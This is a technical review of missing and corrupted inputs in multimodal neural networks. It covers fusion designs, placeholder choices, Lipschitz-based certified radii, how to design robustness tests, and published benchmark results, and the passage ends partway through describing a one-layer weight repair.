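# Missing and corrupted inputs in multimodal neural networks, and the Lipschitz bounds claimed for them

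## Fused models, lost inputs and Lipschitz constants

A multimodal neural network makes one prediction from two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as video, sound, images or text. Engineers combine modalities because each carries information the others lack. For example, a voice can reveal anger when the speaker's face is turned away from the camera. But a model that always had both picture and sound during training may do badly when one of them is missing.

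Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Solution to the 10th ABAW Expression Recognition Challenge*, built a model that gives one of eight labels (anger, happiness, neutral and so on) to every frame of Aff-Wild2, a collection of videos of people in uncontrolled, everyday conditions. When people in these videos cover their faces or walk out of shot, the camera supplies nothing useful. Kim and Riggan (2026), in *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features*, measured the effect of losing video on models that estimate how positive and how intense an emotion is from the same kind of footage. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the annotators and 0 means none, one baseline scored 0.373 with both inputs and 0.021 after the experimenters replaced its video features with zeros. Most losses are smaller. Sui, Tan and colleagues found in *Do More Modalities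 Always Help?* (2026) that removing the image from text-and-image models lowered scores by anything from 0.08 to 20.29 points out of 100.

Anyone building or evaluating a fused model has to ask how much its performance drops when an input is missing, and what they can prove about that drop in advance.

### Encoders, embeddings and fusion

Sound, pictures and text come in incompatible shapes, so most models first use a separate encoder for each modality to convert it into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. Fusion is the step that combines these embeddings. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven, 2026) compares seven fusion methods for recognising household activities from wrist sensors that record motion, sound and humidity. Three encoders each turned a ten-second window into an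 embedding of 128 numbers. Because the embeddings were always the same size, the fusion method could be changed without changing the encoders.

Early fusion joins the features before the model makes any prediction. The simplest method is concatenation, which turns the embeddings (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.1) into (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, −0.1) and gives the longer vector to one classifier. This classifier can learn from combinations of features, for example that humid air together with repetitive arm movement is stronger evidence of washing dishes than either is alone.

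Late fusion gives each modality its own classifier and combines their predictions. *BanClickThumb* (2026), a study of clickbait in Bengali YouTube videos, uses the rule P = α·P_text + (1 − α)·P_image, where α lies between 0 and 1. If the text classifier gives a clickbait probability of 0.9, the image classifier gives 0.4, and α is 0.6, the fused probability is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. This is static weighting, because the same α applies to every video. Yu and colleagues also tried a static rule, as a baseline, and got their best result with a weight of 0.7 on the picture and 0.3 on the sound. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.4436, only slightly above the 0.4368 for the picture alone. The drawback is that when the camera fails, the visual branch still gets 70% of the weight.

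Researchers do not agree on the names for types of fusion. Mohamady and colleagues use "early fusion" only for joining raw sensor readings and call concatenating embeddings "late embedding fusion". In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026), concatenating embeddings is early fusion, and late fusion means training another classifier on the separate probabilities, without a weighted average. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking what each formula joins.

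Attention-based fusion computes the weights from the example itself, so it is a form of dynamic weighting. It relies on a function called softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of item i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for video, sound and text into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the fused vector is the weighted sum of the embeddings. *CLARGA* (Patapati, 2025) finishes fusion this way, with scores that depend on each modality's embedding and on a query vector fixed by training. Many models instead use cross-attention, which computes new weights at each time step. The network compares each moment of the audio with every moment of the video, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights for an average of the video features. Yu and colleagues do this in both directions.

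More complex fusion methods do not reliably perform better. In the household-activity comparison, concatenation scored an F1 of 0.817 and a gate that sets weights for each example scored 0.827, while three attention designs scored between 0.787 and 0.795. A learned weighted sum of separate predictions scored 0.747, only slightly above sound alone at 0.734. The study had only twenty participants, and Mohamady and colleagues suspect that the more complex designs had too little data to fit their extra parameters, so the ranking may not hold on larger datasets.

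### What the network receives when an input fails

A missing modality is absent, while a corrupted one is present but damaged by noise, blur or gaps. Conventional methods multiply each modality's embedding by 1 if the modality is present and by 0 if it is absent. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (Meng and Wei, 2026) also allows any weight in between, so absence becomes the limit of increasing noise. In practice, corruption is harder to detect than absence. Software can check whether a video file exists, but the model has to estimate from the signal whether a microphone has picked up mostly wind. Without that estimate, the encoder embeds the damaged recording like any other, and fusion proceeds as usual.

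The simplest placeholders for a missing modality are zeros and averages, which *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (2024), a survey, lists as the usual baselines. The two are often the same, because engineers commonly standardise each measurement before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the brain's cortex is 2.5 mm thick on average in some dataset, a patient who measures exactly 2.5 mm gets the value 0, and with zero-filling so does a patient whom nobody measured. Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to zero-filling in *AdaptAD*. In their Alzheimer's study, 176 of the 597 participants had a brain scan but no usable table of measurements from it.

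One remedy is to keep the average and add a flag that marks the value as absent. Lepcha and colleagues chose a learned placeholder, a vector whose entries training adjusts along with the rest of the network. With m = 1 for a participant who has measurements and m = 0 for one who does not, the network receives

t′ = m·t + (1 − m)·e

where t is the real embedding and e the learned vector. Training can only find a useful e if it includes cases without the measurements, so the researchers also hid them at random from 30% of participants in the second stage of training. (Hiding whole modalities at random like this is modality dropout.) The argument for the learned vector is sound, but their own ablations, in which they took out one component at a time, credited most of the model's robustness to how well it worked from the scan alone.

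Attention also allows a missing modality to be removed from the average altogether. *MARMOT* (2021) does this with a mask that sets the missing item's score to minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is 0, its weight is 0 as well. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, masking the video gives sound and text weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the video's weight passes to the remaining inputs. Masking fails when nothing is left to average, as when a subject is out of shot for a whole window of 64 frames. Every video score is then minus infinity, and softmax divides zero by zero. Yu and colleagues get round this by unmasking one token so the calculation can finish, then setting the result to zero. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carries the audio features through unchanged.

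Masking has a drawback too, at least in medicine, because it can discard the information that an input is missing. A doctor may skip a test because a patient seems well, in which case the missing result is itself evidence. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) gives this as a reason to fill gaps with a fixed, meaningless value, although its main strategy is masking.

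Some models cannot run with an input missing. LAVCap, which captions sounds with the help of an image, is one of them, so *Listening without Looking* (2025) replaced its images with black or white pictures, or its audio with silence. The "audio-only" condition of *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of emotional reasoning, repeats the first frame of the video. This imitates a lost camera rather poorly, because a still picture of a face can show the emotion that the model has to name.

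Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, compared five ways of handling a missing modality when predicting which of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years: the average, twenty statistically plausible guesses, a learned vector, removal of the modality's token, and the average plus a flag. The choice hardly affected accuracy. The chance that the model ranked a future patient above someone who stayed free of dementia was between 0.881 and 0.897 under all five, and the differences fell within the margin of error. Kamalov then divided the credit for each prediction among the modalities, and between 12% and 23% of it went to modalities that the model had never received. Kamalov had expected this share to be little or nothing with the learned vector and the removed token, but it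 was about 13% for each, so even taking a modality out of the calculation was not neutral. The average plus a flag gave the lowest share, at just under 12%.

### Lipschitz constants and margins

Experiments like these cover the examples that somebody tried. A proof can cover every input in some range, and the usual tool for one is the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for all inputs x and x′ under consideration,

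‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where the double bars measure the length of a vector. For f(x) = 3x + 1, moving the input by 0.2 moves the output by 0.6, and the ratio is 3 wherever one starts, so L = 3. The Lipschitz constant proper is the smallest L that works. As Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021) set out in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, it equals the largest size that the function's derivative reaches.

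A Lipschitz constant depends on which inputs it covers. A global constant covers all possible inputs, while a local one covers only those in some region, usually a small ball around one example. The function x² has constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and constant 20 on the interval from −10 to 10. It has no constant over the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper. A neural network's constant can vary just as much from region to region. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), local bounds tightened by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank, until they were close to the smallest value any correct bound could have.

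A published L may be the exact constant, a proven upper bound on it, or an estimate. The exact constant of a network is hard to compute, so most guarantees use an upper bound. The global bound that takes the least computation multiplies together one number per layer, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes it as typically loose. It can be arbitrarily far above the local constant near a given input, according to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Estimates that come from sampling or searching for steep spots tend to be much smaller, but they aren't guarantees because they may miss a steeper spot.

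When a modality is missing, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the real embedding and its placeholder. Suppose a video embedding is (3, 4) and the function from that embedding to the model's class scores has L = 2. Replacing the embedding with zeros moves the input by 5, so the scores can move by at most 10. If the average embedding is (2, 3), using it as the placeholder moves the input by only 1.41, so the scores can move by at most 2.83. Any guarantee therefore depends on the placeholder. Patapati claims a similar bound for CLARGA, in which the change in the fused vector is proportional to the lost modality's attention weight and the size of the lost input.

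Whether such a change alters the prediction depends on the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Scores of 2.0 for happy, 1.2 for neutral and 0.3 for sad give a margin of 0.8. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in guarantees, uses the score of the true class instead of the predicted class, which gives the same margin when the prediction is correct. Dividing the margin by L√2 gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. The factor of √2 is needed because the margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. If the score vector moves by 1 in that direction, each score changes by about 0.71 and the margin by about 1.41.

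A network with a large L can lose even a large margin within a tiny distance, and a small L doesn't help if training left the margins close to zero. In the example above, the certified radius is 0.8 / (2 × 1.41), or about 0.28. The average embedding lies 1.41 away and the zeros lie 5 away, so the guarantee would cover slight noise in the video embedding but not the loss of the camera with either placeholder.

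## Designing a test for missing and corrupted inputs

The certified radius in the last example was too small to cover the loss of the camera. In such cases, the only evidence comes from running the model without the input, and the result depends on several choices the tester makes beforehand.

### Setting up the test

The tester first lists the combinations of present and absent modalities. M modalities give 2^M − 1 combinations, excluding the one in which every modality is absent. Three modalities therefore give seven: each one alone, the three pairs, and the complete set. The test includes the complete set because training a model to handle missing inputs can lower its score when nothing is missing. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) includes it for the same reason.

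A model with 23 modalities has 8,388,607 possible combinations of available inputs, far too many to test. *EmbraceNet* (2019), which describes a fusion network for sensor data, tested all 255 combinations of eight gas sensors. A second dataset had 19 modalities and therefore 524,287 combinations, so the paper tested at most 1,000 random combinations for each number of working sensors, 14,319 in all. Sampling by number is sensible because purely random draws would mostly leave between 7 and 12 sensors working and almost never just one. A sample can still miss a combination that breaks the model.

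Removing an input on purpose also differs from never having had it. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026) describes a brain-tumour competition with two test sets. One had 36 patients with all three modalities, some of which the organisers withheld. The other had 18 patients whose pathology data was never collected. Such patients may differ from the rest in other ways too, and a test that only deletes inputs can't detect those differences.

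The next step is to choose a placeholder for the missing input. *Buffer replay enhances the robustness of multimodal learning under missing-modality* (2025) uses an empty string for text, an image whose pixels all equal one, and a vector of zeros for sound. The EmbraceNet experiments used the average of the training data for comparison models that needed a full set of inputs. Either is defensible as long as every model in the comparison gets the same placeholder and the choice is reported.

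The tester must also decide where in the network to remove the input, which is easier to get wrong. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid a continuous stretch covering 40% of one or more inputs in short clips of people speaking. Their text encoder, BERT, computes each word's vector partly from the neighbouring words. When they hid the vectors after encoding, the model's F1 on validation data was 0.639, slightly above the 0.634 it got with everything present. When they deleted the words before encoding, it was 0.607. The first test showed no damage, apparently because the remaining vectors still contained information about the hidden words.

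To test corrupted inputs, the tester fixes a list of damage types and a severity scale. *RobustA* (2025), a benchmark for detecting abnormal events in video with sound, uses picture corruptions including fog, rain, motion blur and bit errors, and audio corruptions including reverberation, pitch shift and overlaid sound. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) damages both modalities at once, since real events often do. For example, its "concert" condition brightens the picture and adds loud music. It has 15 such pairs at five severities, or 75 conditions in total. It sets most of the audio noise by signal-to-noise ratio, from 40 decibels down to 0 in steps of 10. At 40 decibels the signal has 10,000 times the power of the noise, and at 0 they have equal power. Damaging each modality separately as well is useful because a test that damages both together can't show which one caused the loss.

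Gaps within an input need their own test conditions. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested six fusion designs on nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets, either removing whole channels or hiding blocks, each 5 to 10% of the recording's length, until about 20% or 50% was gone. Losing whole channels did more harm than gaps on seven of the nine datasets, and the ranking of the designs could reverse between the two kinds of loss. On a set of heart traces, filling in the missing data with a generative model improved classification for gaps but worsened it for missing channels, so testing only gaps would have wrongly suggested that filling helps in both cases.

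The tester then trains a unimodal baseline for each modality, with the same encoder, training examples and tuning effort as the fused model, since a poorly tuned baseline makes the fused model look better than it is. When two of three inputs are available, the tester compares the fused model with a model trained on those two.

If inputs go missing at random, every model must be tested with the same masks (the record of which inputs each example loses). Suppose a test set has 686 clips and each loses its text with probability 0.3. The number of clips without text will typically vary by about 12 between draws. If losing the text lowers the chance of a right answer from 84% to 50%, a difference of 12 clips changes accuracy by about 0.6 points, which is as large as many differences between published methods. Zheng and colleagues generate each mask from the pair (seed, example number), so all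 six designs lose the same channels at the same moments, and at least one input always remains.

Finally, the test reports results separately for each pattern. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) does this so that good results on common patterns can't hide failures on rare ones. Kong and colleagues tested each of the seven subsets of modalities at three rates of loss. Adding a second text model to their network helped in 19 of the 21 conditions and hurt in the other two, where 60% of the text was missing.

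Each line also needs a margin of error. Kong and colleagues resampled their test data 5,000 times and scored both models on each resample. They drew whole videos instead of single clips because clips from one video resemble each other. The gain averaged over clean and damaged inputs was 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.045. For damaged inputs alone, the interval ran from −0.004 to 0.037, so they could not rule out that the second text model made no difference on those inputs in this test set.

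### The two gaps

Two subtractions summarise each pattern. Sui and colleagues define both:

missing-modality gap = score with all inputs − score with the input missing

unimodal gap = score of the unimodal baseline − score with the input missing

Take an invented model that reads text and images and scores 80 with both.

| Input available | Fused model | Baseline trained on that input | Missing-modality gap | Unimodal gap |
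|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 71 | 76 | 9 | 5 |
| Image only | 48 | 60 | 32 | 12 |

Without the image, the fused model's score drops 9 points, from 80 to 71. A text-only model would have scored 76, so 4 of the 9 points are due to not having the image, and the other 5 to how the fused model behaves without it. Sui and colleagues found the same order of scores (fused model first, text-only model next, fused model without its image last) in 26 of 27 text-image settings.

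The 5 points can be recovered, at worst by switching to the text-only model whenever the image fails, but recovering the 4 points would require a better text model. Losing the text lowers the score by 32 points, of which 12 can be recovered by switching to the image-only model. A negative unimodal gap would mean that the fused model performs better without the input than a unimodal model does.

A gap near zero may mean that the model never used the input, rather than that it is robust to losing it. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark for spotting misleading image captions, tested a trained text-and-image model by swapping the test images between examples, then by replacing them with black ones. At most one of 228 predictions changed in any run. The dataset pairs each image with both a true and a false caption, so the image alone can't determine the answer, and the model had learned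 to use only the caption. The text-only baseline scored 94.65 and the fused model 94.56. When the full-input score is no higher than the best unimodal baseline, a small missing-modality gap is not evidence of robustness.

### MissMAC-Bench

*MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough application of these steps to emotion and sentiment. It tests 27 methods on four datasets of people talking. The models use text, sound and video to predict how positive a speaker is in CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, and to name the emotion in IEMOCAP and MELD. The methods fall into four groups: ordinary fusion models trained with random masking, models that align complete and incomplete inputs, models that generate the missing input, and existing networks adapted with small added parts.

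The comparison has two rules. Training may not use knowledge of which inputs will be missing at test time, and one trained model must handle every pattern of missing inputs unchanged. The first rule allows random masking in training, but not masking tuned to the test. CPM-Net and GCNet need to know the pattern during training, so Lin and colleagues included them as declared exceptions. On CMU-MOSI without text, those two methods have two of the four best F1 scores, which is consistent with that knowledge being an advantage.

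The fixed protocol removes the same modality or pair of modalities from every example. The random protocol has two versions. In the first, the missing rate is the share of all modalities absent across the dataset, and it goes up to 0.7 (in practice two thirds, since every example keeps at least one of its three modalities). The second removes each modality of each example with a set probability, but never all three. A probability of 0.5 then leaves one example in seven complete, three in seven without one modality and three in seven without two, so about 43% of the inputs are missing rather than 50%. The top setting, labelled 1.0, means only that every example lacks at least one modality. Scores were higher there than at a missing rate of 0.7, so the two scales aren't directly comparable.

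Lin and colleagues summarize the results of the random protocol with two measures. Competence is the mean score over all the missing conditions, and resilience is the standard deviation of those scores, where smaller is better. A model scoring 80, 70 and 60 has a competence of 70 and a resilience of about 8.2, while one scoring 71, 70 and 69 has the same competence and a resilience of about 0.8. The generating and adapting methods mostly did best on the two measures together. Resilience means little by itself, because a model that gives the same answer to every input has a standard deviation of zero.

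The fixed protocol shows the largest effect. On CMU-MOSI with BERT as the text encoder, 26 methods have results. With text alone, 22 of them have a positive-or-negative F1 between 80.3 and 86.0 out of 100, and the other four score between 63.9 and 74.7. With sound and video alone, all 26 fall to between 25.1 and 58.0. Five of them show the range:

| Method | All inputs (F1) | Text alone (F1) | Sound and video alone (F1) | Sound and video alone (correlation with true score) |
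|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFR-Net | 86.3 | 84.5 | 58.0 | 0.121 |
| GCNet | 85.8 | 85.0 | 57.2 | 0.385 |
| ALMT | 84.8 | 85.2 | 42.3 | 0.054 |
| NIAT | 82.8 | 82.8 | 42.3 | −0.010 |
| MissModal | 86.0 | 84.4 | 25.1 | 0.043 |

MissModal's missing-modality gap is 1.6 points without sound and video and 60.9 points without text. NIAT's scores with all inputs are identical to its scores with text alone on every measure and all four datasets, so either the model ignores sound and video or one row of results was copied from the other by mistake.

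The benchmark's main weakness is that Lin and colleagues did not train separate baselines on the reduced inputs, so readers cannot compute the unimodal gap from the results. A score of 50 without text might reflect badly trained fusion, or it might be close to the best that sound and video allow with 1,284 training clips. They also tested only whole missing modalities and left noise and partial gaps for later work.

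### How results mislead

Averaging over patterns is the most common way to hide a failure. TFR-Net's mean over the two reduced conditions in the table is about 71, but it doesn't get that score in either condition. The tester also can't guess in advance which modality matters most. In sentiment data it is usually the text, but *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* found that on one set of news items, removing the images lowered accuracy by 26.6 points and removing the text lowered it by 8.5. The test should therefore drop each modality in turn and report the worst result next to the mean.

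A model can also score fairly well while giving the same answer to most inputs. *Senti-iFusion* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for an older model, Self-MM. At a missing rate of 0.9, Self-MM labelled most CMU-MOSI clips "weakly negative", and its accuracy was deceptively high because that label is common in the test set.

The scores themselves can reveal a collapse. Of the test clips that aren't neutral, 57.8% have one polarity and 42.2% the other. A model that always answers with the polarity whose share is p is right on a fraction p of the clips. The F1 that these papers use weights each polarity by its share, and for such a model it comes to

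2p² / (1 + p)

which is 0.423 for the commoner polarity and 0.251 for the rarer one. In Li and colleagues' own results for video alone, a model called LNLN has an accuracy of 0.5777 and an F1 of 0.4231. It was giving one answer to every clip, and it had the highest accuracy of the six models tested.

The same two numbers appear in MissMAC-Bench. Without text, four methods on CMU-MOSI have an F1 of exactly 42.3 and a fifth has 25.1. The correlation between their predictions and the true scores is between −0.010 and 0.054. Each of the five almost certainly gave every clip the same polarity. They include NIAT and MissModal, although Lin and colleagues single out those two as robust when few modalities remain. That may be fair when the remaining input is text. Printing the constant-answer score and the number of predictions per class beside each result would reveal this problem without further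 experiments.

Many published tests use the same missing rate in training and testing. *Learning from Reliable Latent Prompts for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* (2026) trains and tests with, for example, all of the images and 30% of the texts. Li and colleagues assume consistent missing patterns across training, validation and testing, and Zheng and colleagues do so deliberately, to represent hospital records that are already incomplete when they arrive. Matching the rates is legitimate, but it tests something narrower than how a model behaves when a sensor fails unexpectedly. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest the difference matters, since gradually increasing dropout during training helped within the range covered in training. Testing one trained model at several rates, including some not used in training, shows whether its robustness extends beyond that range.

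Modalities also tend to fail at different rates, which a single average rate hides. *MissBench* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared a condition in which sound, video and text each went missing 30% of the time with one in which the rates were 10%, 20% and 60%, which have the same mean. On CMU-MOSI, the two-way accuracy of a method called Ada2I fell from 70.4% under equal rates to 57.5% under unequal ones, moving it from first to last among six methods. GCNet moved from fifth to first, with 64.3% under unequal rates.

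Some of this drop comes from losing more text, the most informative input. Pham and colleagues gave text the highest missing rate, so the unequal condition removed it twice as often. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the harm of unequal rates from the harm of losing more text. It does show that "30% missing" doesn't fully describe a test. On IEMOCAP, the same change lowered Ada2I's score by only 2.3 points.

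MissBench also provides an index of how evenly a model relies on its M modalities. For each modality, it takes the mean drop in score over the patterns where that modality is absent, divides by the standard deviation, and converts the results into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The index is (log M − H) / log M, where H = −log(p₁² + p₂² + …). Pham and colleagues describe 1 as perfect balance and 0 as domination by one modality, but the printed formula gives the reverse. With three equal shares, H is log 3 and the index is 0, while with a single share of 1, H is 0 and the index is 1. Under equal missing rates, most models score 70 to 90 out of 100 on CMU-MOSI, which Pham and colleagues read as balanced use of the inputs. By the printed formula, those scores mean that one modality dominates, as Lin and colleagues found for text on the same dataset. The released code may compute something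 different from the printed formula, so anyone using the index should first run it on shares whose balance they already know.

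## How much fused models lose, and why

A fused model that loses one of its inputs can do worse than a model that never had that input. Ma, Ren and colleagues (*Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, 2022) showed this for ViLT, a transformer that processes image patches and words as one sequence. They trained it on complete pairs, then tested it with every image but only some of the texts. The tasks were to name a film's genres from its poster and plot summary (MM-IMDb), name a dish from a photo and text (Food-101), and detect hateful memes. Scores are out of 100 and use F1 for the films, accuracy for the dishes, and AUROC for the memes (the chance that the model ranks a hateful meme above a harmless one).

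| Dataset | All texts | 30% of texts | 10% of texts | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | 55.3 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 | 91.9 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

With 10% of the plot summaries, the fused model had more information than the image-only model but scored 12 points lower. The memes were the exception, and neither input is much use alone there. Ma and colleagues also list a score of 35.0 for the fused film model with no plots, which would mean that it improves when the last plots are removed. The image-only model's score is also exactly 35.0, so this is probably the same measurement entered twice.

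The most robust depth at which to fuse the modalities changed with the dataset. With 30% of the texts available, fusing at the last layer instead of the first raised the Food-101 score from 65.9 to 69.1 but lowered the Hateful Memes score from 60.2 to 57.8.

Specialised methods have not clearly solved the problem since. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) tested three of them on hospital data, and they did not reliably beat a simple baseline at any missing rate. MissMAC-Bench, described above, found large losses across 26 methods when text was missing. Sui and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence that the problem extends beyond one network.

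### Losses in 27 text-image settings

They tested nine architectures on three datasets with two possible answers per example: Hateful Memes; SNLI-VE, where the model decides whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence; and a set of chest X-rays with radiology reports. The text-only baseline was the same network with an empty image input in both training and testing. When the fused network was tested without its image, the two therefore had the same architecture and inputs and differed only in their training.

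The fused model without its image scored below the text-only model in all 27 settings. In 26 of them, the fused model with both inputs also beat the text-only model, and in the other the two tied. Removing the image cost 4.74 F1 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. Five settings show how varied the losses were:

| Dataset and architecture | Fused model, both inputs | Text-only model | Fused model, no image |
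|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| SNLI-VE, BLIP-2 | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 |
| Hateful Memes, cross-attention | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| X-rays, concatenation | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 |
| Hateful Memes, cross-attention with larger encoders | 66.93 | 66.93 | 66.85 |

The loss depended strongly on the dataset, with a mean of 9.1 points on SNLI-VE, 3.1 on the X-rays and 2.0 on the memes. The text-only model beat the fused model without its image in all 27 settings, but in six of them the gap was less than half a point, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. Those six leads could be due to chance, though the large gaps are well outside that variation.

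When Sui and colleagues removed the text from the cross-attention models, the models also scored below image-only models on all three datasets, by 3.3 points on the memes, 1.7 on the X-rays and 4.3 on SNLI-VE.

### Lost information

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the missing input contained information the others do not. This part is the fused model's score on complete inputs minus the unimodal baseline's score. For the X-ray model in the table it is 86.41 − 81.94, or 4.5 of the 5.7 points lost. For the cross-attention model on Hateful Memes it is 0.4 of 11.2. Averaged over all 27 settings, lost information accounts for about 1.4 of the 4.74 points, and the other 3.3 are the unimodal gap.

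A text-only model gets 81.85 on SNLI-VE, even though the questions are about pictures, because the wording of the sentences often reveals the answer. This is a known flaw of the dataset, and Sui and colleagues report the same ordering of scores on datasets without it.

A second way to measure lost information is to reconstruct the missing part from everything else. Kong and colleagues tested their sentiment network this way, hiding stretches of 1 to 12 positions. They scored the reconstructions with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a guess no better than the average. As the stretch grew, R² fell from 0.41 to 0.28 for video features and from 0.08 to 0.05 for sound. For text it was slightly below zero at every length. The network could partly infer a hidden face from the words, the voice and the neighbouring frames, but it could not infer hidden words.

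Losing an input should reduce performance less when other inputs carry the same information. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested with the same masks, which brings their results closer to isolating the value of the missing signal, though it doesn't remove every other cause of the loss. On one set of twelve-lead heart recordings, in which all the leads trace the same heartbeat, the network CLIMB lost only 0.014 in AUROC (here on a scale from 0 to 1) when each lead had a 50% chance of being absent. But on a different set of twelve-lead recordings, the network FuseMoE lost 0.075 at the same rate.

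### Reliance on the modality that is easiest to learn

Joint training tends to stop improving the weaker encoder once the stronger one gets the answers right. In a classifier that adds up one score per modality and uses the usual cross-entropy loss, each encoder receives a training signal proportional to 1 − p, where p is the whole model's probability for the correct answer. Suppose the text alone brings p to 0.95. The image encoder then receives a signal proportional to 0.05, a tenth of what it would receive at p = 0.5. It therefore learns slowly, and its weakness can go unnoticed until the text is missing.

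*Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of the visual part alone after different kinds of joint training on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions. Accuracy was 40.1% with a method called OGM-GE and 70.3% with a later one, DGL, so the encoder trained with OGM-GE left useful information in the video unlearned. Both methods are designed to stop one modality from dominating, so ordinary joint training may well do no better than OGM-GE.

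One can isolate the cause of a fused model's performance drop by giving each of its encoders a separate classifier and comparing the classifier's score with that of the unimodal baseline. This comparison involves neither fusion nor placeholders, so a score below the baseline means the encoder learned too little.

Removing each modality in turn doesn't show whether a model relies too heavily on one of them. Ma and colleagues concluded that their film model depended too heavily on text because its score fell from 55.3 to 47.4 without posters and to 35.0 without plots. But plots are also more informative, since a model trained only on plots scores 52.5 and one trained only on posters scores 35.0. Even a model that used both inputs perfectly would lose more without plots. The fused model given only plots scores 5.1 points below the plot-only model, which is better evidence of a fault, though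 that gap could also come from an unfamiliar placeholder for the missing poster.

Attribution also can't show whether a model relies too much on one modality or the others have little to add. Kong and colleagues ran their final model on all eight subsets of text, sound and video, including the empty one, and used Shapley values, which average a modality's effect over every order of adding the inputs. Text had the largest effect on the predicted class in 681 of 728 clips, video in 40 and sound in 7. When they trained their main network on text alone, its average error on a scale from −3 to 3 rose only from 0.597 to 0.601, a change no larger than the difference between random seeds, so sound and video may have had little to add beyond the words. If so, relying heavily on text is reasonable, but it is still a serious risk where the text is expected to fail.

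### Placeholders that were absent from training

A placeholder can cause errors even when the input it replaces carried no useful information. Suppose a classifier adds a text score to an image score and answers "yes" when the total exceeds 2, because image scores averaged 2 in training. A text score of 1 with an average image gives 3, so the answer is "yes". If zeros replace the image and its score becomes 0, the total is 1 and the answer is "no". Every borderline example shifts toward "no" in the same way. Using the average image as the placeholder would have avoided this error, but in a deeper network even the average may be unlike anything in the training data.

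To isolate this cause, the tester keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the placeholder. If the score changes a lot, the placeholder caused part of the loss. Sui and colleagues ran a version of this test on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their fused model answered 50.8% correctly with the right images, 38.9% with no image, and 39.9% with the images shuffled among the questions. A text-only model got 47.2%. Shuffled images lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the images, even though they were ordinary pictures of the kind used in training. An unfamiliar placeholder therefore can't fully explain this model's loss. The model seems to need an image that matches the question, though a wrong image can also mislead it in a way that an empty one does not.

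Training the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE both with and without images raised its score without images from 66.35 to 79.92, close to the text-only score of 81.85. Including the placeholder in training therefore closed most of the unimodal gap. This doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, because the extra training also forces the text path to work by itself, but it does show that the architecture could handle the missing image.

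### The rotation account and a one-layer repair

Sui and colleagues also looked for the cause in the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which typically amplifies some input directions more than others. For example, if a layer turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.1), its output depends mainly on the first coordinate. They used the singular value decomposition to find the main input directions of each layer in the fused model and in the text-only model, then measured the angles between the two sets.

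The cross-attention model on SNLI-VE had the largest loss. Its average angle was 16.0° at one of the layers that fuse text and image, and 1.9° at the final classifier. Across the 27 settings, the angle at the fusion layers correlated positively with the loss. The correlation was 0.91 after the four families of architecture were put on a common scale, and between 0.86 and 0.93 within the three families that had enough settings to judge.

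This is still an association, because nobody varied the rotation while holding everything else constant, and the dataset could affect both the rotation and the loss. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples, compared with 8,500 for the memes and 2,928 for the X-rays, and it had the largest loss in eight of the nine architectures. More training can move a layer further from its text-only counterpart and also teach the model to depend more on images. Putting the families on a common scale doesn't remove differences between datasets.

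Their repair, Geodesic Unlearning, is closer to a test of the idea because it changes the weights directly. It works on one layer of a trained model:

1. Choose the layer. The score adds the angle to a measure of "harm", meaning how much further towards the wrong class the layer's vectors lie for examples the model gets wrong than for those it gets right.
2. Find the eight strongest input directions in that layer of the fused model and of the text-only model.
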